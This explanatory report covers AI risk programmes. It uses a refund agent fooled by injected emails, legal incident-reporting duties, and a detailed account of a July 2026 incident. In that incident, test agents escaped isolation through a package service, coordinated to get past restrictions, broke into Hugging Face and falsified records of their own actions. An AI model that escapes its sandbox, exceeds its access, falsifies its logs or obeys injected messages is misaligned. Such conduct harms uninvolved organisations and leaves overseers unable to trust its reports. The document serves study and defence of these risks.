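An online shop runs a support agent on a model rented from a developer. The agent reads customers' emails and can refund up to $200 without approval. Before launch, testers send it 500 hostile messages. Some claim a manager has already approved the refund, and others contain fake extracts from the shop's refund policy. Two of the 500 cause a wrongful refund, a failure rate of 0.4%.

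The shop expects about 20 hostile messages a day. Its finance director, who owns this entry in the risk register, works out the expected loss:

20 × 0.004 × $200 = $16 a day at most

The shop could easily absorb that, but the figure is based on 20 unrelated messages. By the formula for repeated attempts, one attacker who sends 500 messages has an 87% chance of at least one success, and can then resend the one that worked. The finance director therefore asks the testers to rerun both successful messages 100 times each. If one of them works 30 times, an attacker who sends it 20 times a day would get about six refunds a day, worth up to $1,200, or 75 times the original estimate.

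Two failures are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% range is about 0.05% to 1.4%, so the expected loss from unrelated messages could be from $2 to $58 a day. The persistent attacker's chance of success could be as low as 21% or higher than 99%.

The shop can't retrain the model, so it limits what a successful message can achieve. It lowers the refund limit to $50 and uses separate software to enforce it. The software also checks that the customer paid for the order and hasn't already had a refund, and it returns money only to the original card. An attacker now needs a real, paid order for every refund. Automatic refunds stop for the day once they total $1,500. On a normal day the shop makes 50 genuine refunds of $50 or less, averaging $20, so genuine refunds should seldom reach that total. The expected loss from unrelated messages falls to at most $4 a day, and the shop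 can lose no more than $1,500 in a day, however skilled the attacker is.

A clerk has to approve any refund above $50 and any second refund to the same customer within 30 days. The clerk sees the order record and the customer's original email instead of the agent's summary, because a message that manipulates the agent may also distort that summary.

The vulnerability record lists the model version, the agent's instructions, the two messages, how often each message worked when the testers repeated it, and the new limits. The record stays open because the new limits reduce the risk but don't fix the vulnerability. The shop sends a copy of the record to the model's developer.

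The shop's alert comes from monitoring software that counts messages resembling attempts to manipulate the agent. It suspends automatic refunds when the count is 50 above normal for the day. If the software recognises every hostile message, the attacker gets 50 attempts before the suspension, with an 18% chance that at least one succeeds. If it recognises only half of them, the attacker gets about 100 attempts and a 33% chance. Both figures are much lower than 87%, but they depend on the recognition rate, which the shop has to test.

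The response plan lets the shift supervisor switch off automatic refunds at any hour without asking permission. The agent then keeps answering questions while clerks handle refunds by hand. The plan also names the people who will save the logs, search the past month's emails for the same wording and call the developer.

Finally, the testers write a regression test with 500 new hostile messages and some genuine refund requests, and they repeat the two known messages separately. If the pass mark were zero failures, an unchanged agent would fail 87% of the time, for the same reason that the persistent attacker usually succeeds. If the testers allow up to four failures, an unchanged agent passes 95% of the time, and an agent with a failure rate of 2% fails 97% of the time. An agent whose failure rate has doubled still passes 63% of the time. The $50 limit is much easier to test because it is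 ordinary software, and a single refund of $51 without a clerk's approval means it has failed.

### Handovers, owners and the power to stop a release

All of these measures started from the original test result of 2 in 500, but several people had to add to it.

| From | To | What passes in the refund case | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Testing | Which losses matter, and the warning that attackers repeat what works | Test lead |
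| Testing | Risk assessment | The failure rate with its range, and a list of attacks nobody tried | Finance director |
| Testing | Vulnerability management | The two messages, the exact configuration and the success rates on repetition | Engineer in charge of the agent |
| Vulnerability management | Testing | Each change that needs a retest | Test lead |
| Vulnerability management | Incident response | The open weakness, and what an attack on it would look like in the logs | Shift supervisor |
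| Incident response | The other three | The wording of real attacks, the money lost and the time to containment | The owner of each record |

Details tend to get lost when results pass from one activity to another. If the test report gives only "0.4%", the engineer has no message to reproduce. If the register lists the result only as "low risk", the supervisor has no reason to watch for repeated attempts. Each item also needs one named owner, because people who share a team inbox can easily assume that a colleague has dealt with it.

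The shop should repeat the test when it changes the model version, the agent's instructions, its tools or the data it reads. It should also retest after a successful attack, a near miss or a newly published jailbreak for the same model. Software can enforce part of this by blocking any release that has no recent test result attached. It can't detect a change that the developer makes without telling anyone, so the shop should also retest on a fixed schedule, such as every 90 days.

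Some changes need a new risk assessment but not a new test of the agent. If the sales team wants to raise the limit on automatic refunds from $50 to $100, the agent's failure rate may stay the same while the largest loss per refund doubles. The request should therefore go to the finance director. A retest might well pass and wrongly suggest that nothing important had changed.

In this shop, the test lead can hold a release until the finance director has seen the results, and only the finance director can accept the remaining risk. The product manager, who wants to launch on time, can't overrule either of them. OpenAI's managers had more freedom with the GPT-4o update, which they released despite some testers' unease. The company's Safety Advisory Group can also only make recommendations, though leaders who reject them have to do so knowingly.

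### What developers, deployers and governments can see and change

The shop controls its refund software but not the model, while the developer is in the opposite position. Government testers usually control neither.

| | Frontier developer | Company deploying the model | Government buyer or tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can see | Training data, weights, the model's reasoning, and use of the versions it hosts | Its own instructions, permissions, customer records, complaints and losses | Whatever the developer agrees to show, or the weights if they are public |
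| Can change | Training, refusals, filters, customers' accounts, and whether a version stays available | Instructions, tools, spending limits, approvals, and the choice of model | Nothing in the model, but a buyer can set contract terms or refuse to buy |
| Needs from others | Reports of what went wrong in customers' products | Notice of changes to the model, and repairs to its learned behaviour | Access, and a developer willing to fix what the testers find |

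In the refund case, the developer may be able to read the hostile email, but it can't tell whether the refund was wrongful because the order record is in the shop's database. The shop can check that record, but it can't know whether somebody is sending the same message to a hundred other shops. Only the developer could notice that pattern, and it needs a report from at least one shop to know what to search for.

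OpenAI monitored all of Astra's work as an agent and paused some of its own research on the model. It could do both because it developed Astra, whereas a customer can't do either with a rented model.

A company that buys an AI system can still be liable for what the system does. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger, Jake Moffatt. The chatbot on the airline's website had told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, which was against the airline's policy. Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's information, but the tribunal found that it was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers. On that reasoning, it doesn't matter who built the chatbot. Air Canada could have prevented the loss by checking the chatbot's answers against its own fare rules, a test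 that an outside developer would have had no particular reason to run.

Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak shows how much a deployer can do when it also controls the surrounding application. Most customers control less, so they need written agreement on advance notice of model changes, the option to stay on a tested version for a while, access to logs, and a contact who answers security reports. CISA lists guidance for both deployers and providers. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the US National Security Agency published with CISA and other partners, is for organisations that run AI systems somebody else developed. *Guidelines for secure AI system development* is for providers of any system that uses AI, including systems built on other companies' tools, and both documents apply to the refund shop.

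CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* guides AI providers, developers and adopters on sharing information about AI-related cybersecurity with CISA and its partners. If the shop reported the message that worked, CISA could in principle warn other companies that use the same model. But sharing is voluntary, and a shop that has lost $50 has little reason to spend time on a report. The playbook also covers only cybersecurity, so it would not apply to a chatbot that misstates a fare policy.

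Governments get access to unreleased models mostly by agreement. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, test major new models before and after release. The institute then tested models jointly with its British counterpart before developers released them. The agreements give CAISI no power to delay a release or order a repair.

A tester without that power can still be useful if its findings reach the right engineers. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI's team combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and in some circumstances the attack could have let someone control the computer systems the agent could reach and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the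 time. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day, a result that depended as much on its vulnerability management as on CAISI's testing.

CAISI doesn't need permission to test a model whose weights are public. According to NIST, CAISI evaluated the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It has also signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops ways to analyse data without getting a copy of it. Such methods might let outsiders test a private model more thoroughly without the developer revealing its secrets.

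Governments have more influence as buyers. Under a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the US government, CAISI will support evaluation when agencies procure AI for USAi, a shared platform for federal staff. A developer whose system fails an evaluation can lose the sale. In April 2025, the White House budget office also required agencies to test AI that significantly affects people's rights or safety before use, assess its impact and monitor it afterwards. An agency that can't meet these requirements has to stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Unlike the testing agreements, these rules connect testing to monitoring and give someone the authority to stop a system's use.

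### Legal duties that go beyond testing

Since 2025, lawmakers have started to require the largest developers to connect some of these activities. The main texts are the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and the laws of three US states. The table lists the incident deadlines as of early October 2026.

| Text | Whom it covers | Start date | Deadline for reporting an incident |
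|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10^25 training operations | AI Act duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
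| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | 1 January 2026 | 15 days after discovery |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe it did |
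| Illinois, SB 315 | The same thresholds | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. In that case the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

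The EU Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with binding duties in the AI Act. Providers that don't sign it, such as Meta, must show compliance another way. The safety chapter requires signatories to identify systemic risks, evaluate their models, bring in independent evaluators in many cases, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before going ahead. They must report on each model to the EU's AI Office and keep monitoring it after release. While a serious incident is unresolved, they must update their incident report at least every four weeks, then send a final one within 60 days of resolving it. The AI Act also lets the European Commission restrict or recall a model, a power that none of the three state laws gives a regulator.

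California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, secures unreleased weights and responds to critical incidents. It must also explain how the developer reviews its assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The developer must send summaries of risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The law's starting date is 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review.

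The law New York first passed in 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments she agreed with the legislature brought it closer to California's law. The amended text, in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no ban on release, but its requirements for the published framework are slightly stricter than California's. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, whereas California's law requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it.

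The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any departures and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes this as the first state law to mandate independent audits of frontier models, though the auditor checks whether the developer meets the law's requirements. These include the duty to follow its own framework, so a developer could pass by faithfully following a weak one.

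The list of subjects for the frameworks includes testing, risk assessment and incident response, but very little on vulnerability management. Developers have to protect unreleased weights, but the three laws don't require them to accept or rank reports of weaknesses in a model's behaviour, or to fix those weaknesses. The nearest duty is to give the public some means of contacting the developer. A general email address would probably satisfy that duty, and a company could leave the refund shop's report unanswered while complying with all three laws.

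### What counts as an incident

The three states also define a critical safety incident in the same narrow way. The definition covers theft or alteration of a model's weights and loss of control over a model, but only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury as a result. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a single event in which the model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The last category is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It requires no injury, but it excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it.

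Under the state definitions, a developer would not have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody was hurt. Under the EU Code, the same theft could count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days. The state definitions also exclude near misses, unless they involve that kind of deception. Authorities will therefore hear about many events only after somebody is hurt.

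This narrowness was deliberate. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that amendments limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million. A broader definition would have produced more reports, and officials might have struggled to find the serious ones. That is a fair reason to leave out wrongful refunds but a poor one to leave out stolen weights, since thefts should be rare and a government may need time to prepare for what the thief does next.

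Short deadlines force developers to connect monitoring with response. If a monitor gives an engineer in New York good reason to suspect a critical incident at six o'clock on a Friday evening, the 72-hour deadline falls at six on Monday evening. The engineer has to know whom to call over the weekend, and somebody has to be able to judge the incident and file the report. California's 15-day deadline leaves time to arrange this after the incident. The Cal OES page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially.

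The penalties are a weaker incentive. New York and Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest of these developers, with just over $500 million in annual revenue, the first fine is at most 0.2% of that revenue. Developers can also be fined for not following their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise little. Publishing the frameworks partly counteracts this, because customers and journalists can compare developers' promises.

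None of these four texts covers the refund shop, which trains no frontier models. Ordinary consumer, contract and privacy law applies to it, as it did to Air Canada, but the shop can mostly choose its own refund limit, alert and response plan.

### A certificate and a White House accord

A company like the shop might choose to follow ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023 for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. It requires a management system that includes policies, assigned responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and a process for correcting problems. An outside certifier can check that the system exists and that staff follow it. The standard therefore comes closer than any of the four legal texts to describing how the activities fit together in general.

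Certification applies to the organisation's processes, so it doesn't show that a particular agent resists hostile messages. The shop could hold a certificate and still have a failure rate of 0.4%, as long as it had assessed the risk and assigned somebody to deal with it. The standard sets no deadline for telling a government about an incident, and a company has no legal obligation to follow the standard unless a contract or regulation requires it.

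The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, has even less legal force. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that abandons it faces no fine, and unlike Illinois, it does not require companies to publish the audit. It may still matter inside the companies if the board committees can stop a release, since directors outrank the product managers who usually want to go ahead.

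### How many organisations have these connections

There is little evidence on how organisations connect the four activities. No published survey seems to measure how often they add test results to a risk register, or how often they write a new regression test after an incident. Surveys mostly ask whether a company has a policy, which is easier to answer.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* for 2025 covered 600 organisations that had suffered a breach. It found that 63% had no policy for governing AI or were still writing one. Among those with a policy, only 34% regularly checked for AI tools that staff were using without permission. Organisations that have suffered a breach may be worse prepared than average, and IBM sells security products. Still, the 34% figure suggests that many organisations write a policy without arranging to check whether staff follow it.

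A December 2024 audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) came closer to answering the question. It reviewed federal agencies' first AI risk assessments for critical infrastructure, such as energy and water. No agency had fully evaluated the level of risk by combining how likely an event was with how much harm it would do, so none had fully matched its safeguards to its risks. In the refund case, this would be like choosing a refund limit without working out either the $16 or the $1,500. The assessments covered whole sectors and were made under new guidance nearly two years ago, so the finding may not apply to individual companies today.

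The California Office of Emergency Services' first annual report on critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to its *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's first report is due a year later, and Illinois's by 1 January 2029. Johnson (2025) notes in CalMatters that California will anonymise its report, so the public won't learn which models were involved. New York and Illinois will also publish only anonymised totals. Because the definition of an incident is so narrow, a report of zero incidents could mean that developers had good programmes, that they missed incidents, or that nothing they noticed had injured anyone.

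Illinois's audits should be more informative because the auditors will examine internal controls whether or not there has been an incident. However, the audits will cover only a few very large developers, and no comparable audit is planned for the far more numerous companies that deploy their models.

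## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Outsiders can follow how the four activities connected in one recent incident almost day by day. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents when the agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. Both companies later published detailed accounts, and OpenAI let outside investigators study the agents' behaviour. Some OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble about six weeks before the break-in.

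### A hacking test that relied on isolation

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the company wanted to measure the most its models could do in order to decide what safeguards they needed. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model of similar size, which it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The research model did most of the damage. OpenAI (2026) called it a pre-release model in its first statement, on 21 July, but added a week later that the company had never intended to release the model.

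OpenAI reduced refusals and switched off the classifiers that block hacking requests, as is usual when evaluators want a model's best performance. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it also ran the test without the automated monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It already used those monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents. OpenAI could have used them in the test without defeating its purpose, because a monitor that only reads the reasoning doesn't make an agent worse at hacking. The cost of computing power may have been a reason for leaving them out, since OpenAI says it now uses much more of it for monitoring.

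That left isolation as the main protection. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI ran on its own computers. Many of the agents shared one login to it. Isolation therefore depended on Artifactory withstanding agents that were being tested on how well they could break into software.

The choice of tasks encouraged cheating and made an escape more likely. The benchmark's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible, and none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them. These were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its customers can, and found afterwards that agents were more likely to misbehave the longer they worked.

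### Warnings from May to July

On 8 May, an agent in a training run couldn't open files it needed and tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory. Four days later, another agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. OpenAI had meant these agents to work alone, but others found the notes and began to leave their own. By 26 May, some had used Artifactory to get onto the internet. Around that time, a team at OpenAI noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access.

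On 27 June, a security tool flagged a scan of the internal research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the run. OpenAI has not explained why the staff gave this advice. The activity was at least a near-miss under the definitions in the guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA.

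Agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory the day before that alert, but OpenAI reports finding this only on 5 July, after the agents' activity had overloaded the service and shut it down. OpenAI quickly took Artifactory offline, closed the route the agents had used, removed the shared login from new work and rebuilt the service. On 6 July it reported the flaw privately to JFrog. It resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July, and early on 8 July agents were on the internet again. They then exploited a separate flaw that nobody had known about.

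The repair stopped a known method but not the next one, the same limitation as retesting a model with only the original prompt. OpenAI had also treated the matter mainly as a flaw in Artifactory. The agents' habit of working together to get around restrictions was at least as serious, and rebuilding the service did not change it. Incident response leaders didn't know about the message board at that point, or didn't see why it mattered, although their on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier and another team had seen agents use it in May.

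### When the intrusion began and who noticed it

| Date in July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July | First action in Hugging Face's reconstruction, on another company's computers |
| 11 July | Agents get internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 and run their first command there at 16:07 |
| 13 July | Last recorded action, at 14:14; Hugging Face cuts off access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
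| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data are affected |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI at 12:03; responders begin stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

Published accounts disagree about the length of the attack because they measure different things. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, a period of roughly four and a half days that includes preparation elsewhere. A passage quoted by skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, gives roughly two and a half days for the time inside Hugging Face's own systems, which fits OpenAI's dates of 11 to 13 July. Washington Examiner's *Hugging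 Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) reports that the agent was inside for two and a half days before the attack, apparently a misreading of the same figure.

Hugging Face and OpenAI detected the activity on different dates. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says that staff detected the intrusion "earlier this week". The company probably detected the agents on Monday 13 July, since it cut off access that day. OpenAI's first statement said its security team had discovered the activity internally, but that refers to the alert of 19 July, which concerned OpenAI's systems and came six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended.

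OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents were responsible, nine days after they broke in. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials during its internal investigation and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked them because the intruder had used them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

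The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed connected with ExploitGym and a similar benchmark. They also got into a test application run by a customer of the cloud service Modal, and used leaked credentials for an account on another service. Meanwhile, agents continued to attack OpenAI's network until 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that these agents could read 956 secrets stored there, including credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

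### What METR's investigators found

OpenAI invited METR to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The great majority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took no part. But of the 533 that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined the attack. Some agents refused, and OpenAI quotes one that called the hacking "clearly unethical" in its reasoning.

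Both companies initially described the attack as an attempt to steal the benchmark's answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to generate the flags themselves within hours of meeting on the message board. The agents expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the flags, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to evade this check. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include one, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

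At least 96 of the transcripts showed agents falsifying the recorded results of their own actions. The examples were small trials, but the investigators couldn't rule out better-hidden falsification. This matters to evaluators who rely on transcripts to catch cheating. OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless OpenAI and METR mean different logs.

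The three investigators, two from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and focused on 7 to 13 July. They used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit. OpenAI set the dates and could remove non-public information, though the investigators say they flagged any important removals.

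The investigators' figures are good evidence of what the agents did, but the agreement excluded the safeguards and OpenAI's response, so the public depends on OpenAI's own account of those. In a forum discussion of the *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, one commenter called these limits surprising but noted that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back when their data proved incomplete.

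### Which activities failed

| Activity | What worked | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The runs revealed hacking ability that OpenAI had not seen used against real systems | OpenAI set tasks that no model had solved, without teaching the agents when to stop |
| Risk assessment | After the incident, OpenAI required a review before evaluations could resume | OpenAI relied on isolation to contain agents trained to be persistent, and left its reasoning monitors out |
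| Vulnerability management | OpenAI closed the first flaw and told JFrog within about a day of finding it | The repair covered one route and left the agents' behaviour as it was |
| Incident response | Hugging Face removed the intruder; OpenAI began stopping runs within six hours of the July alert | OpenAI let the June run continue, did not pass on early warnings, and missed the attack while it was happening |

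Some decisions are hard to assign to one part of the programme. The on-call staff may have misjudged the danger on 27 June, which would be a failure of incident response. Or they may have had no rule for when to stop a run, which would be the fault of whoever planned for the risk. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on this, which suggests the second explanation but doesn't confirm it. The 7 July restart is also hard to assign, because OpenAI doesn't say who approved it or whether anyone reassessed the risk first.

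It is also unclear how much Hugging Face could have prevented. The agents used passwords and access tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly, and software flaws that nobody had reported, which managing known vulnerabilities does little to protect against. But Hugging Face promised that serious alerts would page someone within minutes on any day of the week, and the intrusion happened mostly over a weekend, so its response may have been slow to start.

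JFrog's part of the incident went better. Willison (2026) notes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog's release notes list eight CVE identifiers credited to OpenAI. There is no CVE identifier for an AI agent's tendency to exceed its instructions.

### Test incidents at other companies

Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios. Anthropic disclosed its cases on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three models, including Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, broke into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. In its exercises that July, the UK's AISI also saw agents take unsanctioned action on the live internet.

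In all these cases, a test that its owners thought they controlled reached people who had never agreed to take part. A careful check before the run might have caught Anthropic's configuration mistakes, but not the unknown flaws that OpenAI's agents found. An evaluator needs a second, independent barrier against such flaws, or a monitor that somebody acts on. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* says METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants developers to log such cases systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's own investigation.

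### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running on 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. It encrypted the model's weights and moved them to restricted storage. It paused reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release and moved staff to security and safety work. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*.

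OpenAI then moved high-risk work into stronger sandboxes with two separate layers of network isolation. It now requires reasoning monitors for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, on-call staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, work continued unless somebody decided to stop it. OpenAI is also specifying who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. It is training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible.

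OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents often described their plans openly. But OpenAI made its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the claim is weaker evidence of how they would handle something new. Earlier warning is also not enough by itself, since OpenAI had a warning two weeks before the break-in. The 30-minute rule is therefore at least as important as the better monitors.

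Anthropic stopped its external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August. Both companies temporarily gave up some testing to reduce the danger it posed, so they learned less about their models' abilities during that period.

### OpenAI's lessons and its critics

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". It expects criminals to use groups of cooperating agents, and advises other organisations to have several independent defences because no single one will be enough. In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra, one of METR's investigators, also called the incident a major warning shot and added that it might be the last.

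The technical report is less convincing where OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. These factors were not rare individually, even if the combination was. OpenAI itself found that agents probed forbidden parts of their environment more often as training went on, and that the training sometimes rewarded them for it. Impossible tasks are common enough that other researchers have built experiments around them.

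SANS ISC's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that isolating code, limiting credentials and preparing for incidents are old advice, and that only the attacker's speed and autonomy are new. Hugging Face advises others to have an open-weight model ready to run on their own computers before an incident. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code, so the staff ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own computers instead.

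OpenAI's openness has also been disputed. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported early calls for a fuller account. OpenAI responded a month later with the technical report. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had asked for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence.

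In the Fortune article *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) writes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and that the company didn't know about the breach until a week afterwards. She also points out that OpenAI's report omits the prompt given to the agents, includes no code and has less technical detail than Hugging Face's account. The prompt would show whether OpenAI had told the agents what was off limits. METR's investigators included the prompts and instructions in their list of questions, so this is a gap in OpenAI's own account. The missing reasons for the decisions of 27 June and 7 July are a larger gap for judging the organisation.

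OpenAI described its responsibility differently in two documents published on the same day. Its technical report says the early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the accompanying post says they "should have". Schneier asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI under the US computer crime law. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, notes that the offence requires knowingly hacking someone, which would be hard to show here. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states have asked it to preserve its internal documents, which may show who decided to let the June run continue and why.

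## Whether a full programme is stronger evidence than testing

OpenAI had people testing models, assessing risks, fixing vulnerabilities and responding to incidents, and its agents still broke into Hugging Face. A company that does all four doesn't automatically have better grounds for trusting its system than one that only tests. The argument that it does has three premises:

1. The four activities catch different failures, so a flaw that one of them misses may not get past the others.
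2. Each activity corrects mistakes in the others. An incident, for example, can reveal that a test was too easy.
3. The activities leave records that an outsider can check.

People infer from a full programme that the system probably has fewer serious flaws and that any remaining flaw will do less harm. Monitoring that begins at release can't support the first conclusion on release day, because it has produced no data yet. It can support the second if the company has already shown that it can detect a failure and stop it. That may be enough for the refund shop, but a hospital where one wrong dose can kill also needs evidence for the first.

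### How much a second activity adds

The incidents described earlier partly support the first premise. ChatGPT's users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, after OpenAI's tests had missed it, and Hugging Face's staff detected an intrusion that OpenAI's responders hadn't seen. In both cases the people who noticed had information that the testers lacked.

The value of a second activity depends on whether it misses the same flaws as the first. Suppose testing and monitoring each miss 40% of flaws. If their misses are independent, 16% of flaws (0.4 × 0.4) go undetected. If they miss the same flaws, 40% go undetected, and monitoring finds nothing that testing missed.

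Separate teams don't guarantee independence, because some flaws are harder for everyone to find. Suppose half the flaws are easy to find and half are hard, and two activities each miss 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones. Each activity then misses 40% of all flaws. Together they miss 1% of the easy flaws (0.1 × 0.1) and 49% of the hard ones (0.7 × 0.7), an average of 25%, compared with 16% (0.4 × 0.4) if their misses were independent.

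The last column below shows what this means for an assessor who thought a flaw was 50% likely to exist and has since seen a clean test and a clean monitoring record.

| Overlap between the two activities | Flaws that both miss | Chance that the flaw is still there |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring catches everything that testing misses | 0% | 0% |
| Independent misses | 16% | 14% |
| Independent except that some flaws are harder | 25% | 20% |
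| The same blind spots | 40% | 29% |

The first row shows that a company can do better than independence if it designs its monitoring around what its tests do badly.

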